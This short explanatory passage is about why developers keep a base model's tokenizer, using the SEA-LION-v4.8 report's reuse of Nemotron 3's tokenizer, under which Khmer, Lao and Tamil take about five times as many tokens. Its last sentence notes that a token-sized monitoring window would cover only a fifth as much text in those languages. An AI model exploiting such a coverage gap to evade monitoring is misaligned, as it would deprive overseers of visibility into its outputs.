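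Developers who build on an existing model often keep its tokenizer, because a new one would require new input and output vectors. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on models for Southeast Asian languages, gives this reason for keeping the tokenizer of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. In the 30-billion-parameter version, Khmer, Lao and Tamil take about five times as many tokens as they did with the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A monitoring window or buffer sized in tokens for the earlier model would cover about a fifth as much text in those languages.
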